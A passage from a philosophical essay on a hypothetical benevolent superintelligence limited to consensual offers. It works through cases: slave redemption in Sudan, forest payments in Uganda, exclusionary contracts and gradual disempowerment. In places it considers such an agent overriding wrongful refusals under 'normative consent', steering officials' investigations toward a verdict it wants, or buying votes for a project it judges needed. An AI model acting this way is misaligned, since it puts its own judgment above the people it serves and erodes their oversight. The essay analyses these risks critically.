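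In the dam case, a liability rule could save the valley where a consent-only agent would fail, though it might underpay some owners. In the jailer case, it would give the wrong answer, because the jailer could keep his prisoner as long as he paid damages. Calabresi and Melamed give a similar explanation of why the law doesn't just charge a thief for what he takes. The thief could have made the owner an offer, and his willingness to pay a court's estimate doesn't prove that he values the thing more than the owner does. They think it even less acceptable for a court to set a price on a violent attack.

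A property rule should therefore protect the prisoner's freedom, but Calabresi and Melamed stress that such a rule is worthless unless somebody enforces it. If a man owns a cabbage patch and a bigger neighbour wants a cabbage, the neighbour will get it unless the state intervenes. A consent-only agent can respect everyone's entitlements but can't use force to protect them, so it depends on others to do that.

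For the infectious person, the law could choose any of four rules that Calabresi and Melamed set out for pollution:

- His neighbours may make him stay at home and owe him nothing.
- He may go out, but he must compensate the people he harms.
- He may go out, and the neighbours can only pay him to stay at home.
- The neighbours may make him stay at home, but they must compensate him.

Suppose that a man would lose 20 by staying home for two weeks, and that this would spare 1,000 neighbours an average loss of 0.1 each, or 100 in total. The net benefit is 80. A consent-only agent can secure this benefit if the man accepts payment to stay home, but not if he refuses at any price.

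The fourth rule suits a carrier who is not to blame. Many philosophers think that a person's right can be overridden to prevent a much greater harm, but that the person still has the right and so deserves compensation. A carrier who infects people deliberately is more like an attacker, and nobody would owe him anything for stopping him.

A liability rule would let doctors take Shimp's marrow and pay him for it, which the court would not allow. The judge left open a milder rule that would let Shimp refuse but make him pay McFall damages. A consent-only agent couldn't impose either rule.

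### Estlund's normative consent

The court upheld a refusal that it thought morally wrong. Estlund (2005), in *Political Authority and the Tyranny of Non-Consent*, argues that some wrongful refusals should have no effect. His subject is authority, by which he means the moral power to require someone to act by telling them to. Many people believe that nobody has authority over an adult who hasn't consented to it. Estlund points out that, on this view, consent counts only if it meets certain standards, such as freedom from coercion, but a refusal always counts, whatever the reason.

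In Estlund's example, a flight attendant is trying to help the injured after a plane crash and tells a passenger named Joe to do as she says. Joe would be wrong to refuse, but if authority always requires consent, refusing would free him from hers: "lucky for Joe, he is despicable". Estlund finds this implausible. He proposes that when it would be wrong to refuse someone's authority, the refusal can be void, and the person then has the same duty to obey as if he had agreed. He calls this normative consent. Joe would have to obey even if the attendant made a small mistake, such as sending him for bandages when water was more urgent.

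Normative consent would not let an agent use force. Estlund accepts that some wrongful refusals still bind other people. If you have lent me your car several times, I may be wrong to refuse to lend you mine, but you still may not take it. The same is true of a refusal of sex. By contrast, a roommate who never lets you play the stereo eventually loses the power to forbid it. Estlund doesn't claim to know exactly which refusals bind, but he notes that ignoring a refusal about a car or sex would mean interfering with someone's property or body, while ignoring a refusal of authority only creates a duty to obey. If a health officer tells the infectious man to stay at home, he may have a duty to do so even if he rejects her authority, but she may not lock him in on that basis.

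One objection is that the injured passengers' need already gives Joe a duty to obey, so the consent he should have given adds nothing. Estlund replies that whether Joe ought to accept a new authority is a different question from whether he is already under one. That is true, but it doesn't explain why Joe is bound by an agreement he should have made but didn't. Edmundson (2011) argues that theories of this kind have too few of the virtues of real consent to justify political obligation. Estlund defends his view in *Reply to Copp, Gaus, Richardson, and Edmundson*.

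Estlund thinks that a person can be bound even if nobody asked him, as long as it would have been wrong for him to refuse. If a superintelligence acted on this idea, the risk would be as great as if it treated predicted consent as permission. It would know far more than anyone else, so it would often resemble the flight attendant in Estlund's example, and it would also judge which refusals were wrong.

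### What the agent can still do for the victims

Many kinds of help need only the victim's agreement. The agent can warn a woman that her partner is dangerous and offer her a safe place to live, money and a job in another town. It can also keep the partner out of a shelter it owns, because locking its own door is not a use of force against him. But she has to give up her home while he keeps his.

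The agent can warn people at risk from an infection and offer them masks or a vaccine, if one exists. It can also deliver food to the infectious person so that he has less reason to go out. If he told the agent about his illness in confidence, a warning might betray him, so the agent should explain in advance what it would disclose.

Shimp's refusal might have been the easiest to deal with. He had specific fears, and an agent with enough medical skill could have offered to test whether the chemicals had affected him, found a less painful procedure, and promised to pay for any lasting injury. McFall's life depended on Shimp only because medicine at the time had no alternative, so if Shimp still refused, the agent could have looked for another donor or tried to develop a treatment that didn't need one.

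A prisoner can't leave, and a warning doesn't help him. The agent could try to pay the jailer to release him, though this might encourage other people to take prisoners. Some people would refuse any payment. Even Krier, who is optimistic about bargaining, concedes that it can't stop someone who plans to release a pathogen.

### Help through lawful authorities

A court or police force may be able to act where the agent can't. If officials ask for help, the agent can offer them evidence, advice or equipment, which they are free to decline. A court might then order the prisoner's release, and officers could open the cell.

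To some extent this only moves the force to someone else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes three people who work together to kill a victim. Annabel makes the arrows, Annika dips them in poison and Andy shoots them. The two women seem as guilty as Andy. Some philosophers think that enabling harm is easier to justify than doing it, but few would say that enabling it needs no justification. An agent that armed the police would share responsibility for what they did with the weapons.

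But the decision also moves to someone else, which matters if unchecked power is the main reason for the ban. The court can hear the jailer's side and reject the agent's evidence, and in a democracy voters can change the law. *Public Conception of Political Authority* describes legitimate officials as acting "in our name" rather than "for us". On this view, the officials' rules must reflect the citizens' perspective, and the citizens are then responsible for those rules.

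The decision belongs to the officials only if they can judge the agent's advice for themselves. An agent could design an investigation that leads an honest judge to the verdict the agent wants, like the prosecutor in the example about persuasion. Police who have always found its advice correct might also stop checking it. The agent should therefore hand over evidence that helps the accused and offer the defence the same assistance as the prosecution. Evidence is also safer to provide than weapons, which would let the officials use more force without giving them a better reason to.

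A strict critic might object that the jailer never consented to the court's authority. But the agent's own contracts also rely on courts whenever a deposit isn't enough to make people keep their word. If the agent had to avoid any involvement with force that others use, it would also have to give up many ordinary trades.

Sometimes the authorities won't help. The court in Pennsylvania refused McFall's request, and a government that imprisons its critics is unlikely to ask anyone to help free them. The agent could publish evidence of their innocence, support their families and shelter anyone who escaped. If the government ignored the evidence and turned down every offer, the prisoners would stay in prison, even if the agent could have freed them without hurting anyone.

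## Paying people to stop doing harm

A jailer who is unmoved by evidence or appeals to conscience may still release his prisoner for money, and an agent limited to consensual offers is free to offer it.

Paying someone to stop doing harm works well under three conditions. The person must be doing the harm for gain, so that money can make up for what he loses by stopping. The superintelligence must be able to check that he has stopped. And other people must not be able to profit by starting to do harm and waiting to be paid to stop.

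### Forest owners in Uganda

When a Ugandan farmer cuts down his trees, he gets timber and land for crops, but the carbon released adds to warming that mostly harms other people. *Cash for carbon* (Jayachandran, de Laat and colleagues, 2017) reports a trial in 121 villages. In 60 of them, chosen at random, forest owners could receive 70,000 Ugandan shillings a year for each hectare they conserved. Over the two-year programme, tree cover fell by 4.2 percent in those villages and by 9.1 percent in the others, so the offer prevented a little over half the loss.

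The case comes close to meeting all three conditions. Most owners presumably cut trees for money, and satellite images show whether the trees are still standing. Nobody can quickly grow a forest just to threaten to cut it down. Jayachandran and colleagues found no evidence that owners who took the money cut trees on nearby land instead.

Even without payments, about 91 percent of the tree cover survived, so many owners must have received money for trees they would have kept anyway. The programme was still good value. *Cash for carbon* puts its benefit at $1.11 per tonne of carbon dioxide and its cost at $0.46. These figures are for delayed emissions. Owners can fell their trees once the payments end, so an agent that wants the forest to last may have to keep paying.

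### Britain's payment to slave owners

In 1833 the British Parliament abolished slavery in most of the empire and granted the owners £20 million. According to History of Parliament's *1833 Slavery Abolition Act* (2024), this was 40 percent of government spending that year. The encyclopedia article *Slavery Abolition Act 1833* puts the number of people freed at about 800,000, so the owners received an average of £25 for each person.

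Parliament's £20 million payment to slave owners wasn't an offer, because the owners had to give up their slaves whether or not they liked the price. Parliament included the money to appease the pro-slavery lobby. A consent-only agent with the same sum would have had to reach a deal with each owner. Researchers at University College London have traced awards to 46,000 of them, according to a case study for REF 2021, a British assessment of university research. Some would surely have held out for more, and others could have sold their slaves to the agent and bought new ones, which Parliament prevented by outlawing slavery.

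A rich agent could have offered to supply the money and left Parliament to compel the slaveholders. But Parliament would also have set the terms, and the terms it chose were poor for the enslaved. Enslaved people received no compensation, and only children under six were freed at once. Adults had to keep working under a system called apprenticeship.

### Buying freedom in Sudan

During Sudan's civil war, the government armed militias from the Baggara, a group of cattle-herding Arab tribes. The militias raided villages of the Dinka people in the south, killed many of the men and carried off women and children as slaves. From 1995 Christian Solidarity International (CSI), a Swiss-based charity, paid to free them. In *My Career Redeeming Slaves*, Eibner (1999) describes paying an Arab middleman in cash, at about $50 a person, then the price of two goats. He writes that CSI had freed 15,447 people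 by October 1999.

The Wilson Quarterly's *Africa's New Slave Trade* quotes the journalist Richard Miniter's objection that the buyers were "keeping prices high and creating a powerful incentive for raids". The evidence on prices is mixed. According to Human Rights Watch's *Slavery and Slave Redemption in the Sudan* (2002), some Dinka families complained that foreigners had made it more expensive to buy back their relatives. But the scholar Jok Madut Jok found that the price stayed at around $50 after the foreigners arrived.

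*Slave Redemption When it Takes Time to Redeem Slaves* (Rogers and Swinnerton, 2004) cites Jok's finding but argues that a steady price is weak evidence that redemption doesn't encourage raids. In its model, a raider has to search for a buyer after taking a captive. Extra buyers shorten his search, and he values money more the sooner he gets it, so more raids become worthwhile even if each captive still sells for $50.

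Nobody knows whether the number of raids rose. Human Rights Watch could not find out, partly because almost nobody kept records and partly because the southern rebels had begun arming Dinka herders, which made raiding more dangerous. Eibner says there were far fewer raids in 1999 than in 1998, but he too gives most of the credit to the rebels' defences.

Economic theory suggests that buying slaves' freedom reduces the number of people in slavery but increases the number who are captured. Cowen and Tabarrok illustrate this with invented figures in *Slave Redemption When the Supply Curve Is Not Perfectly Inelastic*.

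| | Before | With redeemers |
|---|---|---|
| Price of a captive | $15 | $30 |
| People captured and sold | 1,000 | 2,200 |
| People whom redeemers free | 0 | 1,600 |
| People left in slavery | 1,000 | 600 |

The redeemers free 1,600 people, but 1,200 of them would not have been enslaved without the extra demand. The redeemers spend $48,000 to reduce slavery by 400 people, or $120 per person, although the price of each person's freedom is $30. The economists Bunzl consulted in *Fusion* say that buying ten people's freedom leads to at most ten new enslavements, and usually fewer.

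Whether this is an improvement depends on what happens during capture. In Sudan, raiders killed the men, raped and beat the women and burned the villages, so even captives who were soon freed had suffered terribly. Rogers and Swinnerton therefore advise extreme caution in such cases. They are less worried about trafficking by deception, where the worst treatment often begins only after the victim reaches her destination.

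Their model also implies that redeemers can free only new captives at the usual price, because a slave is worth more than that to an owner who is using her labour. Eibner's interviews don't fit this prediction. One woman he helped to free had spent two years with her owner, and a boy had spent about three years in captivity.

CSI also had trouble checking whether the people it paid to free were really slaves. Human Rights Watch describes newspaper investigations in which witnesses said that rebel soldiers had posed as Arab middlemen, and rebel officials admitted that some of the "freed" children had never been slaves. By February 2000 CSI claimed to have freed 25,053 people, according to Mail & Guardian's *NGO buys back slaves* (2000). But a database cited in Sources' *Slavery in Sudan* lists only about 11,000 abductions over twenty years. The database may well be incomplete, but the figures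 are so far apart that a donor couldn't tell how much good the money was doing. A more capable agent could first collect the names of missing people from their families and pay only for those on the list. That would prevent most of the fraud, but it wouldn't remove the incentive to raid.

Some Dinka and Baggara communities had found a better arrangement, in which the Dinka let Baggara herders use their pastures and rivers in the dry season and the herders stopped raiding in return. This rewarded the herders for keeping the peace and gave them nothing extra for taking captives. A consent-only agent could add to such a deal, for example by digging wells that both sides could use while the truce lasted. However, the Sudanese government often tried to break these truces because it wanted the raids to weaken the rebels.

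### How a generous payer can create harm

Suppose a mill owner gains 40 by dumping waste in a river, and the waste does 100 of damage downstream. An agent would pay up to V = 100 to stop him. The owner knows this and bargains for 70. The deal creates a net gain of 60, because it prevents 100 of damage and the owner gives up 40.

A neighbour considers building a second mill that would do the same damage. It would cost him 50 and earn him only 40, so without the agent he wouldn't build it. But if he expects the agent to pay him 70 to close it, he can build it, close it and make a profit of 20. The 50 spent on building it is wasted, and two such newcomers would waste more than the first deal gained.

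Starting a harm is profitable whenever the payment for stopping it exceeds the cost of making the threat. A harmer who bargains well can push the payment up to V, so any harm that costs less than V to threaten becomes worth starting. If the agent bought out factory farms, starting new ones in order to be bought out could become profitable in the same way.

A lower price can avoid the problem. If the agent pays 45, the first owner accepts because he gives up only 40, and the neighbour doesn't build a mill because it would cost him 50. But this works only if people believe that the agent will never pay more, and no price works if a threat costs less than the owner gives up. If someone could poison the river with a barrel of chemicals that costs 5, any payment large enough to satisfy the mill owner would also reward the poisoner.

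The agent can also make harm harder to start. Forests take so long to grow that nobody can quickly plant one to get paid for not cutting it down. Parliament's ban on slavery had a similar effect. In Sudan, the government made raiding easier by supplying weapons and transport. An agent limited to consensual offers couldn't ban the raids, but it could give villagers an alarm system or help them move away, as Rogers and Swinnerton suggest.

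### Rules about whom to pay

The agent could instead limit whom it pays. The rules below reduce the incentive to start new harm, but each abandons some victims.

| Rule | Why new harm pays less | Victims it abandons |
|---|---|---|
| Cut-off date: pay only to end harm that began before a fixed date | Harm that starts later earns nothing | Everyone whose captivity or other harm began after the date |
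| Past conduct only: base the payment on what each person was doing before the scheme, and pay if he stops | Doing more harm doesn't increase the payment | Victims missing from the records, and those whose captors now want more than their past conduct entitles them to |
| No new entrants: pay only people who were already doing harm | Outsiders gain nothing by joining in | Victims of newcomers |

The cut-off date must come before the announcement, or people will rush to do harm before the deadline. It gives the clearest protection against new harm but can be very cruel. If the agent had used one in Sudan, it would have paid to free a girl whom raiders took in May but left her sister, taken in June, in slavery.

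Basing payments on past conduct requires good records, which Sudan lacked. Refusing new entrants is the weakest of the three rules, because an experienced raider could still take more captives to sell, and a newcomer could sell his captives through an experienced raider.

All of these rules, like the dam sponsor's deadline, fail if people expect a benevolent agent to give in. The agent might have to leave the second sister in captivity to be believed. A government can instead enforce a cut-off by punishing anyone who starts new harm, and can then rescue the new victims as well.

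### People who can't be bought

Payment also fails when the harm isn't done mainly for gain. Sudan's government wanted to defeat the rebels. Human Rights Watch found that some slaveholders thought they were doing their captives a favour by bringing them into a superior culture. A slaveholder who believes this may not think of his captives' freedom as something to sell.

An offer of money can even make matters worse. For *Sacred bounds on rational resolution of violent political conflict* (2007), Ginges, Atran and colleagues surveyed 601 Israeli settlers, 535 Palestinian refugees and 719 Palestinian students about hypothetical peace deals. All participants disliked the compromises in these deals, and some treated the issue as a sacred value, meaning they would not trade it for peace however much their people gained. Among the settlers, 46 percent felt this way about giving up any part of the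 Land of Israel.

Each participant saw one of three versions of a deal. In one of the settlers' versions, Israel would give up 99 percent of the West Bank and accept a Palestinian state. Another added $1 billion a year from the United States for a hundred years. The third included no money, but the Palestinians would give up their claim to a right of return, which was sacred to them.

The added benefits reduced anger and support for violent opposition among settlers and students without a sacred value at stake, as an economist would expect, but increased both among those with one and among absolutist refugees. The benefits that backfired included money and, in a version shown to some settlers, the promise of a life free from war and terrorism.

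A sacrifice by the other side worked better. When the opponent also gave up something sacred, the odds of intense anger among absolutist students fell by about half, and the odds of intense support for violence among absolutist settlers fell by three quarters. These were survey answers about imaginary deals, and people may behave differently in a real negotiation. However, one of the researchers, Scott Atran, says in a 2018 article for the Library of Social Science that offers of money or peace also backfired in research with Indonesians, Indians, Afghans and Iranians.

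A consent-only agent should therefore find out whether a refusal is about price before it raises its offer. It can tell each side which gesture might persuade the other, but it can't make the gesture for them. Paying a side to make it may not work either, because an apology would probably mean less to the people receiving it if they knew the agent had bought it, and the agent would have to tell them.

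### Whether it is wrong to pay wrongdoers

One moral objection is that the payment rewards people for doing wrong. The slave owners of 1833 received £20 million, while the people they had enslaved received nothing. Another objection is that such a deal treats the victim's right as something the wrongdoer can sell. The Act of 1833, as quoted in the student history project *Reparations*, promised compensation to the persons "hitherto entitled to the Services of such slaves". This wording implies that the owners had a right to those services, which adds to the insult of having one's freedom bought.

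Victims and their families may care more about ending the harm than about whether the payment insults them. Akuac Malong, a 13-year-old Dinka girl who had spent more than half her life in slavery, was among 132 people whose freedom a foreign charity bought for $13,200. "I thought it would be better to die than to remain a slave," she says in The Christian Science Monitor's *Buying Freedom*. Human Rights Watch opposed the purchases in 2002, but it also reported that the captives' families and chiefs welcomed them.

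This seems a good answer to both objections. A mother who pays a kidnapper doesn't accept that he owned her child. She pays because he has the power to keep the child, and she can still think he belongs in prison. The agent could likewise call its payment a ransom rather than compensation, and pay the victim too. It would have to decide whether to give the police evidence against the captor afterwards, and if he asked, it couldn't lie about its plans. Some captors would then refuse to deal.

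When payments lead to new harm, the people whom raiders capture next are victims too, so the victims' point of view doesn't settle the matter. In the textbook example, 1,600 people could thank the redeemers, but 1,200 of them could also blame the redeemers for their capture. Akuac's family could welcome the payment for her, but they couldn't accept the risk of capture on behalf of a family in the next village.

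## Harm done by offers that people accept

A deal can hurt people who never agreed to it, as payments for captives may have done in Sudan. It can also hurt the people who accept it, if each acceptance makes things worse for the others. A consent-only agent could do either kind of harm without using force, lying or ignoring a refusal.

### Risks to bystanders

The consent-only rule allows ordinary risks to bystanders, but it is unclear how much risk counts as ordinary. Suppose the agent delivers vaccines by truck, and each trip has a one-in-ten-million chance of killing a pedestrian. Hardly anyone would object to one trip, but 100 million trips would kill ten pedestrians on average, none of whom agreed to the risk.

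Railton (1985) argues in *Locke, Stock, and Peril* that theories of natural rights in John Locke's tradition, including Nozick's, are either too strict or too lax about such cases. If owners have a right against every uninvited intrusion, a little exhaust drifting into one garden violates it, and a theory that people associate with leaving business alone would have to restrict business severely. But if only actual damage violates a right, people may expose each other to any danger that happens to cause no damage, such as by firing a rifle across a crowded square and hitting nobody. Railton thinks this should especially trouble those who see Lockean rights as an expression of Kant's respect for persons, and that most attempts to amend the theory create new problems.

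Nozick objects that letting people cross boundaries and pay afterwards would cause fear. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, a man hears that somebody slipped outside a house, broke his arm and collected $2,000, and thinks him lucky. If a stranger then told this man "I may break your arm in the next month" and promised him $2,000 if it happened, he would spend the month jumping at noises. The attacker could pay his victims for their fear as well as their injuries. But many people who were never attacked would also be afraid, and no particular attacker would owe them anything. Nozick concludes that society may prohibit acts that people would fear even with full compensation guaranteed. Borrowing a stranger's car without asking is different, since few people would fear it if they knew they would be paid.

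Nozick would let people forbid acts that merely risk harm if the risk is too great, provided that they compensate anyone the ban seriously disadvantages. For instance, people who forbid someone with epilepsy to drive would owe that person compensation. Nozick never found a precise principle for deciding how much risk is too much.

### The paralysis argument

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) extends the problem to acts as ordinary as driving to the supermarket. The drive slightly delays other people, some of whom were going to conceive a child that day. A delay of a few milliseconds probably changes which sperm fertilises the egg, so a different child is born. That child will grow up to cause some car crashes and prevent others, and to affect further conceptions. Over the centuries the drive may cause and prevent thousands of deaths, and the driver can't know which.

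Many moral theories hold that doing harm is worse than allowing it, and that the reasons against harming someone are stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone equally. Suppose a death that you cause counts double, while a death that you prevent or merely allow counts once. If driving to the shops causes 1,000 deaths and prevents 1,000, it scores 1,000 − 2,000 = −1,000. If you stay at home, about as many people will die or survive as a result, but you will only have allowed this, so the score is 1,000 − 1,000 = 0. The benefits of a shopping trip are too small to make up the difference, so these theories imply that you should stay at home and avoid nearly everything else you might do. MacAskill and Mogensen regard this conclusion as absurd and take it as evidence against the theories.

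The problem is worse for an agent that hands out cures than for the shopper, because someone who saves a child's life is indirectly responsible for everything the child later does and for all her descendants.

Later harm still counts against whoever makes the offer, even when most of it passes through other people's free choices. An arms trader who supplies a brutal dictator does wrong even though the dictator's men fire the guns, and even if a competitor would have made the sale. The harm also counts when the chain of causes is long and obscure. MacAskill and Mogensen imagine a stage machine with millions of hidden parts. If you press its button knowing that this will leave a woman in the front row dead, you have killed her.

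Their solution is to act for the sake of the distant future, so that the expected long-run good outweighs the long-run harm. On this view "your every motion must be at the service of posterity", which demands a lot of a person. A benevolent superintelligence might not mind, but it could give one patient a cure only if doing so helped posterity.

The consent-only rule as it stands doesn't lead to paralysis, because it forbids certain means without giving extra weight to every harm the agent causes. Beneficence counts harms and benefits equally, so the agent can let the unknown ones cancel out. The rule risks paralysis only if we extend it to protect everyone an offer might hurt. But without any extension, only the agent's goodwill would protect bystanders such as pedestrians.

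### How far to extend the protection

One repair is to let the agent ignore any harm whose probability is below some threshold. MacAskill and Mogensen object with the example of a button that brings you a modest benefit and has a chance, just below the threshold, of killing one person. If you learned that it would instead kill a million people, with the same probability, a fixed threshold would still allow you to press it. It would be better to lower the threshold as the harm gets worse, but a superintelligence would also have to apply it to all its actions together, because each vaccine trip passes any plausible test and the programme still kills ten people. With a limit on the whole programme, the agent could keep delivering vaccines but would have to find safer trucks or routes.

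A limit on total risk can include only the risks that the agent has some evidence about, because otherwise the unknown effects of every trip would put the agent far over the limit. The philosopher James Lenman holds that effects which even an ideally conscientious person couldn't foresee are, as a rule, morally irrelevant. MacAskill and Mogensen doubt that anyone can draw the line between foreseeable and unforeseeable effects in the right place. Wherever the line lies, a superintelligence would foresee more of its effects than a person does, so it would be responsible for more of them.

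Another repair is a fair exchange of risks, in which the agent may endanger people if each of them can expect to gain overall. A villager gains if the vaccine lowers his yearly risk of death by one in a thousand and the trucks raise it by one in a million. His neighbour who declines the vaccine gets only the danger from the trucks, so the agent should offer her something else, such as a safer road crossing.

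MacAskill and Mogensen reject fair exchange as a general excuse because of a case from Frances Kamm. A town considers buying an ambulance whose software disables the brakes whenever running someone over would save a greater number of patients on board. Everyone in town might be safer with this ambulance, yet using it seems wrong. Their verdict is convincing for a machine that will knowingly run over a particular person, but less so for ordinary accidents that the driver tries to avoid. Fair exchange is also only a form of hypothetical consent, so it may excuse a side effect of the agent's work but can't replace a patient's permission.

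If compensation were enough to make damage permissible, a rich agent could do any damage it could pay to repair, such as knocking down a fence. Assault would still be prohibited under Nozick's argument from fear, and no payment can make up for a pedestrian's death. A rule requiring compensation for damage also wouldn't cover the man with the rifle, because he did no damage.

The agent would have the most freedom if only violations of rights counted. Nozick says in a footnote that an act can't be prohibited just because it makes others worse off; it must also cross the boundary of their rights. A free cure may bankrupt the maker of the old drug, but the maker had no right to its customers. The agent's aim should still take such losses into account. If a free pump is worth 90 to a farmer, costs the agent 10 and costs a local pump seller 20 in lost profit, the gift does 60 units of good, not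 80. The agent might do better to buy the pump from the seller.

A philosophy blog post, *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), reports a suggestion by David O'Brien that draws on the doctrine of double effect, which distinguishes harm that a person intends from harm that he merely foresees. If moral constraints cover only harm that we intend or use as a means, shoppers can go shopping, because they don't intend any distant crashes their trips cause. But a driver hurrying to rescue five people would also be allowed to run over a woman on a narrow path, since he doesn't intend her death. Most people who believe in constraints want to forbid that too. According to the post, they probably object because the woman is in plain view and the distant victims aren't, which is probably not a good enough reason to treat them differently.

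These repairs might work in combination, though none works alone. The agent would need permission for anything it does to a particular person. It would limit the total known physical danger from its work and ensure that the people who bear the danger also benefit. Business losses would count against an offer without ruling it out. Most gifts and trades would meet these conditions. A project that puts its neighbours in serious danger, such as an experimental reactor, would still need all their signatures, so it would face the same vetoes as the dam.

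### When everyone accepts and everyone loses

Suppose three households use a village shop that needs two regular customers to stay open. If it closes, all three lose 10, including any that had already stopped going there. An agent thinks the village would be better off without the shop, so it promises to pay each household that signs a contract to shop elsewhere. The payment is 1 if neither of the other households signs, 11 if exactly one does, and 1 if both do.

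| What a household does | Neither of the others signs | One of the others signs | Both of the others sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs | 1 | −10 + 11 = 1 | −10 + 1 = −9 |
| Refuses | 0 | 0 | −10 |

Each household is better off by 1 if it signs, whatever the others do, so all three sign. The shop closes, the households lose 30 in total, and the agent pays them 3 in total. Each household ends up 9 worse off than if the agent had never come to the village.

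The payment of 11 removes a household's only good reason to refuse, which is that its own signature might close the shop. The agent never has to make this payment. The same technique let an agent coordinate people with promises it never had to keep, but here it harms the people who receive the promises. The agent could do the same damage for 3 cents by offering 0.01, 10.01 and 0.01.

Every household consented voluntarily, in the ordinary sense of the word. The offer also satisfies the participation constraint, but that constraint compares signing with refusing after the others have received the same offer, when refusing is worth −10 rather than 0.

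Even if the agent showed all three households the table and explained exactly what would happen, signing would still be best for each of them. They could protect themselves by all agreeing not to sign. Three neighbours can probably manage that, but thousands of strangers would find it much harder.

### Contracts that make free riding pay

*The Freedom to Contract and the Free-Rider Problem* (Neeman 1999) studies offers of this kind to large groups. In its main example, a monopolist that wants to keep a rival out of its market offers customers a small discount if they promise never to buy from anyone else. It also guarantees that they will always pay slightly less than its other customers, so they lose nothing by accepting, even if the rival arrives and prices fall.

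Suppose there are 10,001 customers, the rival needs 5,001 of them to be free to buy from it, and its arrival would save every customer $500. The monopolist offers each customer $10 to sign a contract not to buy from the rival. A customer's refusal matters only if exactly 5,000 of the other 10,000 also refuse. Even if each of them is as likely to refuse as to sign, the chance of this is about 0.8 percent, so refusing is worth about $4 to her and she takes the $10. If everyone reasons as she does, the monopolist pays about $100,000 and its customers miss out on about $5 million in savings. With a million customers, 50 cents each would be enough.

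Neeman's general model also has an equilibrium in which just enough customers refuse, because each of them knows that the rival will arrive only if she refuses. He argues that this won't last in a large group. If there is even a small chance that some people will sign or refuse whatever happens, nobody can be sure that her own decision matters. He proves that the chance that it matters falls to zero as the group grows, and that everyone who responds to incentives then signs.

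He gives two other examples:

- Early in the twentieth century, many American employers hired only workers who promised not to join a union, under what unions called yellow-dog contracts. In Neeman's model, an employer offers the union wage and a small bonus to anyone who stays out of the union. Each worker does better by accepting. When they have all accepted there is no union left, and the employer can cut everyone's pay. Congress made such contracts unenforceable in 1932.
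- All the voters in a referendum prefer policy A, and a foreign company prefers policy B. If they may sell their votes, the company can buy them for almost nothing, because no single vote is likely to decide the result.

A consent-only agent could buy an election this way without breaking any of its rules. It might even do so with good intentions. If voters were about to reject a flood barrier that the agent was sure they needed, buying their votes would be cheaper than persuading them.

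Exclusionary contracts can do harm when a monopolist offers them to a large group of customers. Each member will agree to give up a cheaper supplier for much less than full compensation, because she compares the payment with the tiny effect of her own signature. A single buyer would demand full compensation, so the monopolist could afford the contract only if it were efficient. Economists once applied this reasoning to customers in general and doubted that such contracts could do much harm. Aaron Director and Edward Levi made the argument in 1956, and Richard Posner and Robert Bork later repeated it.

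Neeman describes three other studies that also find inefficient exclusion, each for a different reason. In Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton's model, the seller and its customers use the contract to extract money from the new firm. Eric Rasmusen, Mark Ramseyer and John Wiley argue that customers have trouble coordinating, and may all sign because each expects the others to. Ilya Segal and Michael Whinston let the monopolist offer customers different terms. In the village, an agent could close the shop for 20.2 by paying two households 10.1 each to sign and offering the third nothing. The third household would lose 10 without having agreed to anything.

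Competition helps, but not always enough. Suppose keeping the rival out is worth 100 to the monopolist, while the rival's arrival would be worth 90 to customers and 30 to the rival. The arrival would then bring 120 in gains and cost the monopolist 100. If the rival needs half the market, it can concentrate its 30 on half the customers, so the monopolist must spend just over 60 to outbid it for every customer. Since it would lose 100 if the rival arrived, it can still profit by doing so. Neeman notes that customers could add their own money to the rival's offer, but each would prefer to leave this to the others.

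### Basu's large-numbers argument

Basu (2007), in *Coercion, contract and the limits of the market*, asks when a government may forbid a contract that adults have freely signed and that harms nobody else. He wants an answer that still allows every ordinary Pareto improvement. His large-numbers argument is that a single contract can be harmless even when many such contracts together do harm.

He first shows that this is logically possible with infinitely many people. Suppose everyone is worse off if infinitely many people sign, but nobody minds a finite number of signatures. One more signature never turns a finite number into an infinite one, so no single signature hurts anybody. Yet if everyone who would gain from signing signs, they can all end up worse off.

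His finite version relies on differences too small to notice. Most people can't taste one extra grain of sugar in their coffee, but they can taste a spoonful. Suppose three workers can each sign a contract that gives up some protection at work in return for more pay. Each prefers to sign, and none of them notices when one other worker signs. Allowing the first contract helps one worker and bothers nobody, and the same is true of the second and third. But all three would prefer a workplace where nobody had signed to one where everybody had. A regulator who approved each contract on its merits would reach a result that all three regret.

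Basu therefore favours judging some contracts as a class, including those in which workers accept sexual harassment or dangerous conditions for higher pay. He would ban dangerous jobs to protect workers who especially dislike danger, rather than the workers who want those jobs, because safe jobs may get worse as dangerous contracts spread.

The finite version is easier to accept if the harm to others is real but too small to notice. Suppose 1,001 people can each sign a contract that gives the signer 1 and takes 0.01 from every other person. Each signature does 10 in total damage, though nobody feels it. If everyone signs, each person gains 1 and loses 10. Because contracts like these do harm other people, the case for restricting them is more ordinary than Basu suggests. A superintelligence could add up such losses better than the people who suffer them, so it would have little excuse for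 overlooking them.

Basu shows only that such cases are possible, and says that economists must check whether they occur in any real market. He also warns that keeping a very poor worker out of a dangerous job may cause the worker's family to starve.

Basu makes a separate argument about economies that can settle into more than one state. Where wages are low, parents may send their children to work, which helps to keep wages low. Stopping one child from working makes her family poorer, but stopping all of them at once can raise adult wages enough that the parents no longer want their children to work. A consent-only agent can't ban child labour, but it could offer every family in the region a payment for keeping its children in school. If wages rose as Basu expects, it might be able to end the payments after a few years.

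### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) makes a much larger claim of this type. It argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to work, pay taxes, fight and create. As AI takes over these roles, institutions would have less reason to respond to human needs. A company that replaces its staff with AI saves money, and an official who lets AI draft decisions works faster. Each such choice takes little influence away from people, but together these choices could leave them with very little. The argument doesn't require any AI system to seize power or deceive anybody.

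One reply to this forecast is that people would still own companies and elect governments even if nobody needed their labour. They would at first, but ownership and voting rights depend on a state to enforce them, and a state that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes might do so less reliably.

A more hopeful reply is that people with trustworthy AI advisers would foresee the danger and organise against it. Better advice would help people who adopt AI because they haven't thought about the long-term effects. It would not be enough in situations like that of the village shop. A firm may understand the argument and still adopt AI, because it would otherwise lose its customers to a firm that did. The advisers would also have to help people make binding agreements.

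Some people would probably gladly give up influence in return for health and wealth, as many now leave politics to others. But someone who trades away a little influence may not realise that millions of others are doing the same, or that together they may be unable to get it back.

A benevolent superintelligence could cause a society to lose its institutions by making generous offers. If it offers every town free administration, teaching and legal advice, each town may sensibly accept, but after a generation few people might know how to run a town. This could happen gradually, just as the wearers of the whispering earring lost their judgement one decision at a time.

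### Making the offer to the whole group

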